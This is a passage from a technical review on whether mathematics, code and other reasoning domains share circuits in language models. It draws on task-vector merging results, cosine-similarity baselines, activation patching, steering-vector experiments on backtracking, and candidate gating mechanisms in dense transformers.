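| BFCL (tool use) | Code | 50.1 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 62.3 | +0.6 | +2.6 |

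Mathematics training alone helped code, but merging the mathematics specialist into the code specialist lowered the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 65.0% to 60.4%. None of the three rows in the toy model has a negative interaction like this one. The merging method, TIES, is a likely cause, since it averages the weight changes that share the dominant sign and discards those with the opposite sign. The code score also fell when the researchers merged in the science specialist (63.8%) or the instruction-following specialist (59.3%), so the loss is not specific to mathematics. Merging in the tool-use specialist raised the score slightly, to 66.5%.

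The tool-use results look more like gating. Neither mathematics nor code training helped tool use on its own, but both vectors raised the score when the tool-use vector was present. TIES tends to lower interactions, which makes positive ones more notable.

However, the researchers sampled only one answer per problem on BFCL, so a difference of two points could be noise. The format of the tool calls could also explain the result. A model that can't write a valid tool call gets no credit for reasoning well about which tool to use, so better reasoning raises the score only after tool-use training has fixed the format. Scoring the choice of tool separately from the syntax of the call would help distinguish the two explanations.

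### Five specialists in one model

Wu and colleagues merged all five of their specialists with task arithmetic. The table compares the merged model with the specialist for each test's domain.

| Test | 4B: base | 4B: specialist | 4B: merged | 8B: base | 8B: specialist | 8B: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 53.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 14.6 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 54.4 |
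| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 58.9 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 43.0 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 25.9 | 42.8 | 37.0 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 58.6 | 64.9 | 63.5 |

The merged models matched or beat the reasoning specialists but kept only 57% and 66% of the instruction-following specialists' gains on IFBench. This loss could occur without interference from the other domains. If gains grew in proportion to λ and the other four vectors had no effect, λ = 0.6 would preserve 60% of the gain.

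The merged models kept the whole gain on code, although they contained only 60% of the code update. In the larger model, simply adding the effects of training on other domains does not explain this. The mathematics specialist scored 43.0% on LiveCodeBench v5, the same as the base model. The summed effects of all five specialists on that test, multiplied by 0.6, give a predicted gain of 5.4 points, but the merged model gained 7.9.

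The vectors may interact, or 60% of the code update may be enough to produce nearly all of its benefit. Scoring the base model plus 0.6 times the code vector would distinguish between these two explanations. Answer length is another possible cause, because the larger merged model already wrote longer answers than the specialists when λ was about 0.5.

Addition fails even more clearly for tool use in the smaller model. Instruction-following training lowered the BFCL score from 63.9% to 54.1%, while tool-use training raised it by 8.3 points. Adding the effects of all five specialists predicts a loss of 1.0 point, but the merged model scored 71.8%, almost as much as the tool-use specialist. Perhaps instruction-following training had disturbed the way the model writes tool calls and the tool-use vector corrected it, but nobody has tested this.

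Studies also differ in which domains keep their gains after a merge. *To Mix or To Merge* used task arithmetic to merge its five specialists. The merged model beat the instruction-following specialist on IFBench (61.6% against 59.5%) but lost most of the code specialist's gain (58.0% against 65.0%). The table shows the reverse pattern, even though both studies used the same five kinds of domain.

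The training method can change whether averaging specialists from two domains raises or lowers their scores. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, averaged pairs of mathematics, science and code specialists trained by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model provides a signal for every token. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaging the mathematics specialist with the code specialist raised the mathematics score from 35.5% to 39.0%. Averaging it with the science specialist lowered the mathematics score to 32.8% and the science score from 48.4% to 45.4%.

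Zhong and colleagues then retrained the specialists with a method that makes performance less sensitive to shifts in the weights, especially the weights that had changed most in the first steps of training. Averaging the mathematics and science specialists now gave scores of 38.8% and 53.5%, both above those of ordinary specialists. The domains and data were the same, so a merge can perform badly more because the weights are fragile than because the circuits are incompatible. They did not test whether specialists trained with reinforcement learning respond the same way.

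### How much alignment to expect by chance

In layer 16 of the models that Wu and colleagues merged, the cosine between the task vectors for mathematics and science was 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger one. For mathematics and code, it was 0.010 and 0.008, respectively. Every pair that included instruction following or tool use had a cosine between −0.0023 and 0.0023.

These numbers look tiny, but random vectors with many entries have cosines that are far smaller. For two random directions in a space of d dimensions, the cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

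1 / √d

A layer of the smaller model has about 100 million weights, which gives a spread of 0.0001. The mathematics–science cosine is more than 200 times this spread, and the mathematics–code cosine is about 100 times. Even a cosine of 0.0023 would be 23 times the spread.

The formula is too strict, because training doesn't change all weights equally or independently. If the updates behaved like random vectors with only one million dimensions, the spread would be 0.001. The values for instruction following and tool use would then be close to chance, while mathematics and science would still be clearly aligned. A better estimate of chance would come from keeping the size of every weight change and flipping the signs at random, in whole blocks of related weights where possible.

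The experimenter also needs to know how high the cosine can realistically go. McClendon provides reference points from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday digital tasks in simulated apps. McClendon trained two specialists from Qwen3-8B, one on the easiest tasks and one on medium-difficulty tasks. Both used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

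| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two random updates of the same shape | below 0.0001 in size |
| The two specialists | 0.06–0.10 |
| One specialist at two points in its training | about 0.8 |

The cosine between the specialists grew during training, from 0.002 after the first round to 0.10 after the ninth, which is evidence that the alignment comes from learning and not from the shape of the LoRA matrices. The last row of the table isn't a fair ceiling because it compares two checkpoints from one run, which share much of their training. Two runs on the same tasks with different random seeds would be a better comparison.

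The two specialists differed in task difficulty but not in domain, and their cosine was only about 0.1, so 0.02 to 0.05 for mathematics and science is much less surprising. The comparison is rough, because Wu and colleagues trained all the weights and measured a single layer, while McClendon measured LoRA updates across the model. But a cosine far below 1 is not enough to show that two specialists learned different things.

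### Does merging match joint training?

McClendon also trained a model jointly on both groups of AppWorld tasks and compared it with merges of the two specialists. Of 168 test tasks, the joint model completed 16.1%, the RAM+ merge 15.5% and the TIES merge 14.3%. The base model completed 6.6%.

The sample is too small to establish that merging and joint training are equivalent. The joint model completed 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge failed, and the merge completed 13 that the joint model failed. The confidence interval for the joint model's score runs from 10.7% to 21.4%, and each model comes from a single training run. But the joint model did better on partial credit, by a statistically significant margin. It passed 54% of each task's automated checks on average, while the merges passed 45% and 46%.

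Models with similar average scores can also differ in particular skills. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a TIES merge of five specialists averaged 61.0% over nine tests, almost the same as a jointly trained model's 61.2%. The researchers then asked models to judge whether their own written reasoning supported a correct answer. The starting model averaged 83.3 on this test and a weight-merged model 82.3, but the jointly trained model averaged only 58.1. An experiment on whether domains share a circuit for checking should therefore test checking directly.

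### Different directions, same function

Two nearly orthogonal updates can improve the same circuit, as in the earlier example of two heads that feed one checking block. Suppose the block responds to the sum of the heads' signals. Mathematics training increases the weight from the first head by 1, and code training increases the weight from the second by 1. The updates are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of zero. But if both heads carry the same signal in both domains, each update strengthens the block's response equally in mathematics and in code, and adding both strengthens it twice as much.

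The updates can also share a useful direction that makes up only a small part of their length. Suppose each update has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction that improves a shared circuit, and the rest of each update is unrelated to the other. The cosine between the two updates is then

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

This is roughly the value Wu and colleagues measured for mathematics and code. Only 1% of each update's squared length would lie in the shared direction, but that 1% could produce all the improvement. The remaining 99% could be side effects of training and differences between the datasets.

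On the 57 easiest AppWorld test tasks, the base model completed 9, the specialist trained on easy tasks completed 18, and the specialist trained on medium tasks completed 17. The two specialists' updates were nearly orthogonal, yet they had similar effects on these tasks. The counts are small, and some of the gain may come from learning how to operate the apps.

The opposite error is also possible, since superposition can place unrelated circuits in the same weights. Cosines are most useful for choosing which pairs of specialists to merge, but they can't replace the four scores.

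As with gradients, a low cosine between task vectors doesn't guarantee that training on one domain will leave the other unharmed. Instruction-following training greatly reduced tool-use performance even though the two task vectors were almost orthogonal.

### Transplanting part of an update

Adding a whole task vector can't show which of its changes matter. Yuan and colleagues transplanted only part of each vector, using three public models that different teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for coding, tool use and remembering information from long documents. The coding model had changed 3.2% of its weights by more than 0.00001, and 6.3% of those changed weights were unique to it. The tool-use model had changed 46.2% of its weights, of which 40.8% were unique to it, and the memory model had changed 54.3%, of which 47.5% were unique to it.

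For each of the three models, the researchers added only its unique changes to the base model. This clearly improved performance in that model's own domain and did almost no harm in the other two. When they divided the changes by three, as averaging three models would, the gains dropped sharply.

These results are consistent with each domain having its own circuit in its own weights, but they don't establish it. The researchers did not transplant the shared changes alone, or a random set of changes matched in number and size, so the changes unique to one model may be no more important than the rest. Whether a weight is unique also depends on which models are compared. When two more models were included, the unique share of the tool-use model's changed weights fell from 40.8% to 26.1%, and the memory model's from 47.5% to 21.9%. Even if only coding training changes a weight, that weight could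 feed a circuit that every domain uses, or open a gate on one.

The complete memory update had a surprisingly large effect on code. The memory model scored 39.3% on LiveBench coding problems, compared with 28.4% for the base model and 37.7% for the coding model. Transplanting the shared and unique parts of the memory update separately would show how much each contributes to this gain. If most of the gain came from the shared part and persisted under lenient scoring, that would favour shared reasoning circuits.

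### Moving a reasoning vector from mathematics to other tasks

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, subtracted the weights of a model fine-tuned on worked solutions to the GSM8K word problems from those of a model trained on the same problems with GRPO:

reasoning vector = θ_GRPO − θ_fine-tuned

The subtraction was meant to remove knowledge common to both models and leave the effect of reinforcement learning. The result isn't a usual task vector, because neither model in the subtraction is the base model. Adding it to another model may also undo changes that fine-tuning would have made.

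The researchers added the vector to the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. The table shows accuracy without any extra prompt.

| Test | 1.5B: before | 1.5B: after | 7B: before | 7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 45.1 | 47.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 38.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and other puzzles) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 27.3 | 28.2 |

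The shared-circuit hypothesis predicts cross effects like the gain in code, but this gain is only 2.2 points, or about four of HumanEval's 164 problems, and each result comes from a single run. The largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, where the smaller model initially scored so low that it may have been failing to give readable answers. Zbeeb and colleagues report larger gains when they also told the model to "think step by step", but they compared those scores with a base model that had not received this instruction.

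In the opposite direction, a vector from reinforcement learning on code raised the GSM8K score by 2.1 points. Subtracting the mathematics vector from the smaller model lowered its GSM8K score from 45.1% to 33.4%. This shows that the vector affects mathematics performance, but subtracting any vector of that size might do damage, and the researchers report no control with a random vector. They also didn't combine the mathematics and code vectors, so they measured each vector's effect on the other domain but not the interaction between the two.

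### Copying activity between models

Cross-model activation patching transplants activations instead of weights. The experimenter runs two models on the same text, copies one part's output from the first into the second, and measures how the second model's next-token probabilities change. A weight transplant carries over only the changes inside the part itself, while copied activations also carry the effects of changes to earlier parts of the first model.

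The difference matters when training has changed a circuit's input. In the study of misleading hints, for example, swapping attention patterns between checkpoints transferred much of the change in behaviour.

To test whether mathematics and code share a checking circuit, the experimenter could have both the base model and the mathematics specialist read a program with a wrong intermediate value, then copy the output of the specialist's checking circuit into the base model. If the circuit is shared, the base model should become more likely to correct the error. If the circuits are parallel, its behavior should not change, because mathematics training did not affect the circuit that checks code.

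A gated circuit is harder to detect by copying activity. If the mathematics specialist's code gate is nearly closed, the copied output is weak, and it would replace a stronger output in the code specialist. In the toy model, this would lower the code specialist's score from 40 to 26. Copying weights would instead raise the score from 40 to 50, because the code specialist would keep its own open gate and receive a stronger circuit. If weights transfer but activity does not, an experimenter would therefore have a reason to look for a gate.

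### Material for the full design

The Olmo 3 RL-Zero checkpoints are well suited to the two-by-two design. The Allen Institute for AI trained them by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Separate runs on mathematics, code and instruction following provide the task vectors, and a run on mixed data provides a jointly trained model for comparison.

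With a few more merges, the experimenter could also separate interactions from diminishing returns. They would build nine models of the form

θ₀ + a × τ_mathematics + b × τ_code

with a and b each set to 0, 0.5 or 1, and score all nine on both domains. If half of the code update already gives nearly all of its gain, this will be visible in the models without any mathematics update. A gate like the one in the toy model has a different signature: the interaction should be about four times as large with two full updates as with two half updates.

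Format is a serious problem when the experiment starts from a base model, since both specialists probably learned to present answers properly. Suppose the circuits are parallel and either vector adds 10 points for format, but the second adds nothing more for it. Code would then score 40 with neither vector, 50 with the mathematics vector, 60 with the code vector and 60 with both. The cross effect of +10 looks like a shared circuit, and the interaction of −10 looks like a ceiling. The experimenter could train one more model with a reward for format alone and substitute its vector for the mathematics vector. If the four code scores stayed the same, the apparent transfer from mathematics would be due to format.

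The instruction-following vector is a second control, because it comes from real training in a domain that depends less on long reasoning. A third control would keep the size of each change in the mathematics vector but randomise its sign, to measure how much a random change of that size harms performance on code.

The most informative addition would be a second mathematics run with a different random seed. Merging the two mathematics specialists would show what happens when both updates serve the same domain. If the cosine between their updates is as low as the one between mathematics and code, the low cosine is not evidence of a difference between domains. If adding the second mathematics vector improves mathematics much more than adding a code vector of the same length does, some of what training changed must be specific to mathematics.

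## Steering one domain with directions found in another

An experimenter can also look for a shared circuit without changing any weights, by using a direction found on mathematics problems to steer the model on programming problems.

### Extracting a direction and choosing controls

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this for three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model. The models worked on 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving. GPT-4o then labelled the passages in which they backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. For each behaviour and layer,

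**v** = (average activity in passages with the behaviour) − (average activity over all the text)

Each passage included the token just before the behaviour, where the model turns towards it. The researchers estimated how much adding **v** at each layer would change the next-token predictions and chose the layer with the largest effect, skipping early layers that mostly encode particular words. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer.

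These vectors control how the models write. But Venhoff and colleagues pooled all ten categories to calculate each vector, and they measured behaviour, not accuracy. A cross-domain test would calculate the backtracking vector from mathematics alone, apply it to code, and do the reverse. It would measure how often the model backtracks and how many answers are right. The same design works for other behaviours, such as setting a subgoal.

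Random directions of equal length are an essential control. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that plain random noise made a reasoning model write "Wait" more often. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* compares each steering vector with N random directions and calculates

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

where k is the number of random directions that do at least as well. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) uses between 5 and 20 of them. With 20, the lowest possible p is 0.048, and with five it is 0.17, so five can never give a convincing result. Ward and colleagues also tried directions for other behaviours, such as deduction, which is a stricter control because these directions occur naturally in the model.

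A direction can also raise accuracy for the wrong reason. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors that seemed to repair logical reasoning. A real repair should do no harm on rules the model already handles correctly, but on those rules a Llama model's vector pushed it towards answering "contradiction", and a Qwen model's vector pushed it towards "entailment" (that one statement follows from another).

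### What each hypothesis predicts

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, used a test that can distinguish better checking from a habit of writing "Wait". They gave models the beginning of a mathematics solution, with and without an arithmetic error, and recorded whether a word such as "wait" or "actually" appeared within the next two sentences. An experimenter could do the same with programs by inserting a wrong variable value and counting how often the model returns to that step.

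The table shows how this count should change, in percentage points, when the experimenter adds a checking direction from mathematics. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | After an error in the code | After a correct step | After an error, with the code gate held open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared checking circuit | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Domain-gated, code gate nearly closed | +2 | 0 | +20 |
| Parallel circuits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
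| Shared habit of writing "Wait" | +20 | +20 | +20 |

In the gated case, the direction works only when the code gate is open. The last column compares two runs with the gate open, so the difference between them excludes the effect of opening it. To open the gate, the experimenter needs a signal that differs between domains, perhaps a vector like the one that switched which fact a model read in the small-graph experiments.

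If the direction has no effect, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer or strength. Before treating the failure as evidence, the experimenter should check that a direction extracted from code works on code at the same settings. A success is also ambiguous, because two separate checking circuits could respond to the same general signal that something is wrong. The experimenter therefore still needs the ablation test.

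As with task vectors, a low cosine between the mathematics and code directions doesn't rule out a shared circuit, so comparing cosines can't replace these tests. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors for one task in several ways. Those found by optimisation had cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value with those found by subtracting averages, yet the two kinds had comparable effects on behaviour.

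### Directions from mathematics that help with code

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered a model with a direction found in mathematics and measured its accuracy on code. They split written solutions into paragraphs and used keywords to sort these into steps that carry out the solution and steps that check it or change approach. The direction was the model's average activity on the first group minus its average on the second. Adding it at paragraph breaks therefore makes a model reconsider less.

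The table gives accuracy on 400 LiveCodeBench programming problems for two of the models that imitate R1. One column shows the effect of just making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely.

| Model | No steering | Words penalised | Direction from code | Direction from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 18.5 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 44.5 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 51.7 |

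The mathematics direction did better on code than the direction extracted from code. Chen and colleagues suggest that their mathematics problems were more varied and so gave a cleaner average. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model away from carrying out the solution lowered its scores from 85.8% to 65.0% on MATH-500 and from 44.5% to 27.5% on code.

In these models, mathematics and code thus seem to share some signal about whether to carry on or reconsider. It is less clear that steering improved reasoning. In the smaller model, penalising a few words gave nearly three-quarters of the gain. The models also always wrote their most likely next token in these runs, which can trap them in loops. With random sampling instead, the smaller model scored 29.6% without steering and 32.2% with it, a gain of 2.6 points rather than ten. The larger model still gained 6.6 points. The comparison includes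 no random directions, and none of the models is an RLVR specialist trained on a single domain.

Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, did use reinforcement learning on mathematics. To get a learning signal from questions the model always fails, trainers can show it the first half of a reference solution as a hint, but no hint is available after training. Le and colleagues therefore trained a steering vector to reproduce the hint's effect. The vector makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer it writes with a hint, and less likely to write the kind it writes without one. They trained the vector and the model together on 15,000 mathematics problems, then tested the model with the vector switched on and off. The table shows how much switching it on raised pass@8.

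| Model | Competition mathematics | Logic (LogiQA) | Code (LiveCodeBench v5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +3.8 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +4.6 | +7.2 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | +3.7 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +4.7 | +3.7 | +1.5 |

All four models improved in both new domains, and three gained more on logic than on mathematics. This result fits a shared circuit and is hard to explain with parallel circuits. But LogiQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 90% of them right at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.75⁸). A vector could therefore greatly raise the share of questions solved within eight attempts merely by making a model's answers more varied.

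The code results are more informative because a model can't guess a working program, but the researchers only compared the model with and without the vector. Testing a random vector of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from variety. The hints came from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so the vector may partly encode how that model sets out its work.

A direction found outside any reasoning domain can affect more than one of them. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) derives a direction from conversations about a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. The direction is Qwen3-8B's average activity just after the text satisfied the rule minus its average activity just before. Adding this direction while the model worked on AIME problems made it backtrack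 less, and subtracting it made it backtrack more. On programming problems, adding it produced shorter programs with fewer comments.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as the model's estimate of whether it is on the right track. This is evidence for a shared confidence signal, which separate mathematics and code circuits could both use. The signal can also be wrong. The researchers trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When asked to use it in variable names, the models wrote fewer comments, as if they were more confident in the program.

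### A base model steered at the right moments

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* measures how much of a trained model's advantage its base model can recover when something else controls which kind of reasoning step it takes and when. The researchers first trained a dictionary of only 5 to 15 entries on the trained model's average activity in each sentence of its solutions. Each entry represents a kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

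They then trained a steering vector for each kind of step in the base model. They ran the base model over the trained model's solutions and found where the two models would have written different tokens. At those positions, they adjusted the vector to move the base model's prediction towards the trained model's, while a small network learned how strongly to apply the vector.

The hybrid model runs both models at once. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the dictionary identifies the kind of step from the trained model's activity, and the matching vector steers the base model, which then writes the token. The score is

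gap recovered = (hybrid's accuracy − base model's accuracy) / (trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy)

The first four models in the table are Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. QwQ-32B was trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
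| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Four R1-imitating models, average | 12% | 10% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 14% | 16% |

For the reinforcement-trained models, the hybrid recovers an average of 76% of the gap between the base and trained models, and the paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform. But in the two larger models, the hybrid recovers only about half of the gap on the harder problems. On MATH500, the 32-billion-parameter base model scores 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the trained model 95.8%, so 14 points remain unexplained.

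The 32-billion-parameter base model scores 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 7-billion-parameter base model's 71.5%. A much larger model should do better on grade-school problems, so the base models were probably failing to show what they could do. Some of the recovered gap may therefore not reflect a difference in reasoning.

The controls, which are stronger than in most steering studies, show that both the content of the vectors and the choice between them matter. On GSM8K and MATH500, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models. Replacing the vectors with random ones of equal length made the hybrid worse than the base model, and choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery to 20–28%. Steering at random positions recovered 28% in the larger model and nothing in the smaller one.

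However, the trained model gives the hybrid more than just "when". The hybrid checks the trained model's output at every token, and each disagreement shows that the base model was about to write something the trained model would not have written. The hybrid steers only 5% to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement-trained pairs and has few vectors to choose from, so it can't get a solution from the trained model this way. But the disagreements can still show where the base model is going wrong, and detecting those errors may require reasoning that the base model lacks.

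All three tests are in mathematics, so the study can't show whether the timing signal differs between domains. The researchers also note that their step categories are biased towards mathematics, although they used questions from many subjects to find them. The result therefore supports a gate that acts at particular moments in a solution, which is compatible with either a shared circuit or parallel ones.

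The method could test domain gating with two specialists, one for mathematics and one for code. The experimenter would train step vectors from the mathematics specialist and use them to steer the base model on programming problems, using either specialist to determine when to apply them. If the circuit is shared, the vectors should help with either specialist's timing. If it is domain-gated, they should help much more with the code specialist's timing. If the circuits are parallel, they should help little with either, while vectors from the code specialist should work.

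### A backtracking direction in a base model

Ward and colleagues looked for the origin of backtracking in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate R1. They ran this model's solutions through both it and the original Llama-3.1-8B, then calculated a backtracking direction from each model's activations. The best results came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

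The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and both made the reasoning model backtrack when added to its tenth layer. Neither made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so later layers must have turned it into backtracking.

Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed a direction that already existed. Training may have opened a gate that had blocked the direction's effect, or built a new part that uses the direction. The hybrid method recovered essentially nothing for this same pair of models, which favours the second explanation, with the new part in the later layers, although a better steering vector might have succeeded. Neither result is about reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues also mixed ten categories of problem, so the direction could work differently in each.

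The direction is also only part of the mechanism, since it was present in much of the text where the model did not backtrack and absent in some places where it did.

### Is backtracking only a habit?

All these experiments are less useful for finding reasoning circuits if backtracking contributes little to the answer. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing the internal signal behind backtracking roughly halved how often models did it without changing how often they were right. This held in several model families, on mathematics and on other reasoning. The backtracking that remained may have been the useful part, so the result doesn't prove that backtracking never helps.

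Removing the hesitation features in the transcoder adapters made answers much shorter while mostly preserving accuracy. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) added features instead and also found that answer length could change with little change in accuracy. They steered the R1-imitating Llama model on 100 MATH500 problems, 81 of which it had solved without steering. Three features that make "wait" less likely lengthened the typical answer by 21% to 39% but left accuracy between 79% and 84%. One that makes "wait" more likely lengthened it by 45% and cut accuracy to 61%.

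The word "wait" usually comes from training data. Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs on base models that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. In Olmo 3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per 1,000 tokens during a late stage of pretraining that included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics later raised it from about 5 to nearly 13.

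In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 solutions that used the word heavily. Reinforcement learning then eliminated the word while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Allowing longer answers did not prevent this. So if a mathematics specialist and a code specialist both write "Wait", they may have inherited it from their common base model.

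Labelling behaviour with a language model, as Venhoff and colleagues did, avoids relying on a single word but introduces other errors. In a check of 60 sentences from Olmo 3, labels from a language model showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning, whereas labels from human experts showed a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%.

The injected-error test also provides evidence that "wait" is more than decoration. The Olmo 3 base model wrote the word after 47.1% of errors and 19.9% of correct steps. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised these rates to 73.7% and 25.4%. If the word were purely a habit, both rates would have risen about equally. However, the test counts uses of the word, not successful corrections, so the model may have become better at noticing errors without always fixing them.

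*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) finds a similar link in models that reason without writing words. The leading answer in their internal state sometimes changes during reasoning, and accuracy was 34% higher on questions where it did. This is a correlation, but a writing habit can't explain it because these models don't write out their reasoning.

Accuracy alone is also an unreliable measure of whether two domains share reasoning circuits. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics to train a single steering vector while keeping the model's weights fixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the start of the base model's answer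 raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. If such a vector also improved accuracy on code, the improvement could come from the opening word rather than from shared reasoning circuits.

A direction that makes a model hesitate in both mathematics and code is weak evidence for a shared reasoning circuit. The evidence would be much stronger if a direction found in mathematics made the model revisit real errors in programs but not correct steps, and increased the number of working programs, while random directions did not have the same effects.

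*Backtracking is Decorative* also contains the steering result closest to the domain-gated hypothesis. In one model, the researchers found that most of the parts behind backtracking were already in the base model, including one that evaluates whether the solution is on the right track. Reinforcement learning added a gate that combines the signals from these parts differently depending on the domain, and the researchers correctly predicted the sign of its effect in every domain they tested. This gate controls a behaviour that seems to matter little for accuracy, so we may not learn much from it about gates on reasoning itself. It was also spread over so many directions that steering with only a few could not reproduce it, so the usual single-vector test would have missed it.

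## Searching for domain gates in dense transformers

Before testing for a domain gate, an experimenter has to find a candidate. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router is the obvious place to start. A dense transformer has no router and runs all its parts on every token, but several of those parts could act as a gate.

### Where a gate could sit

The first possibility is attention. An attention head always distributes a total of 1 across the tokens so far, even when none of them is useful. Many heads put the surplus on the first token, known as the attention sink. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that the value a head copies from the sink is tiny, so a head that attends mainly to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If we ignore all other tokens, the share of attention that goes to a useful token is

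share = eᴸ / (eᴸ + eˢ)

where L is the head's raw score for the useful token and S is its score for the sink. When S exceeds L by 2, the share is only 12%. If a signal lowers S by 3.25, the share rises to 78%, although the useful token has not changed.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found a signal that works this way. They gave models lists of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B-Base, about ninety heads look up the labels of similar sentences, but only when a single direction in the residual stream indicates that some label has appeared more than once. Adding this direction to prompts without repeats lowered the attention sink's score relative to that of the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 in three of these heads. Random directions of the same length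 had little effect. The direction is orthogonal to the one that encodes a sentence's class, so it turns the lookup on without indicating which label is right. It responds to repetition rather than domain, but a domain gate could use the same mechanism.

MLP blocks offer a second place. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron multiplies two readings of the stream **x**:

activity = Swish(**w**_gate · **x**) × (**w**_in · **x**)

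Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. Suppose **w**_in detects an error in an intermediate result and **w**_gate detects program text. If the error reading is 2, the activity is 5.7 when the program reading is 3 and −0.3 when the program reading is −3.

According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU is standard in open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, so these models have many possible gates. But *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports many neurons in which the gate and the branch it multiplies seem to detect the same concept. Such a neuron tests for one concept twice instead of responding to a separate context, so a multiplicative branch is not by itself evidence of a domain gate.

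Normalisation could also act as a gate. Before a block reads the stream, the model divides the stream by its size, so adding a large vector in any direction shrinks everything else. Adding a vector as long as the stream and at right angles to it lengthens the stream by a factof √2, which reduces all the other contributions by 29%. This gate would weaken every feature equally. A random vector of the same length would do the same, so the usual random-direction control would detect this effect.

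Finally, one feature can suppress another. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies models that can sometimes detect when researchers have added a concept such as "bread" to their internal activity. In Gemma 3 27B, some late features promote the default answer, "No". Earlier features respond to the added concept and suppress these late features, which allows the model to report the change. A domain signal could similarly suppress features that block a reasoning circuit.

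### Four conditions for a gate

A candidate should meet four conditions. The first two restate the earlier definition of a gate, and the others exclude signals that help by some other route:

1. It differs by domain. The fairest comparison uses matched problems, such as 17 × 24 written once as an equation and once as a line of code.
2. Changing it alters a shared part's effect while the problem stays fixed.
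3. It does not carry the answer. The same change should work on problems with different answers.
4. Its effect vanishes when the experimenter removes the shared part.

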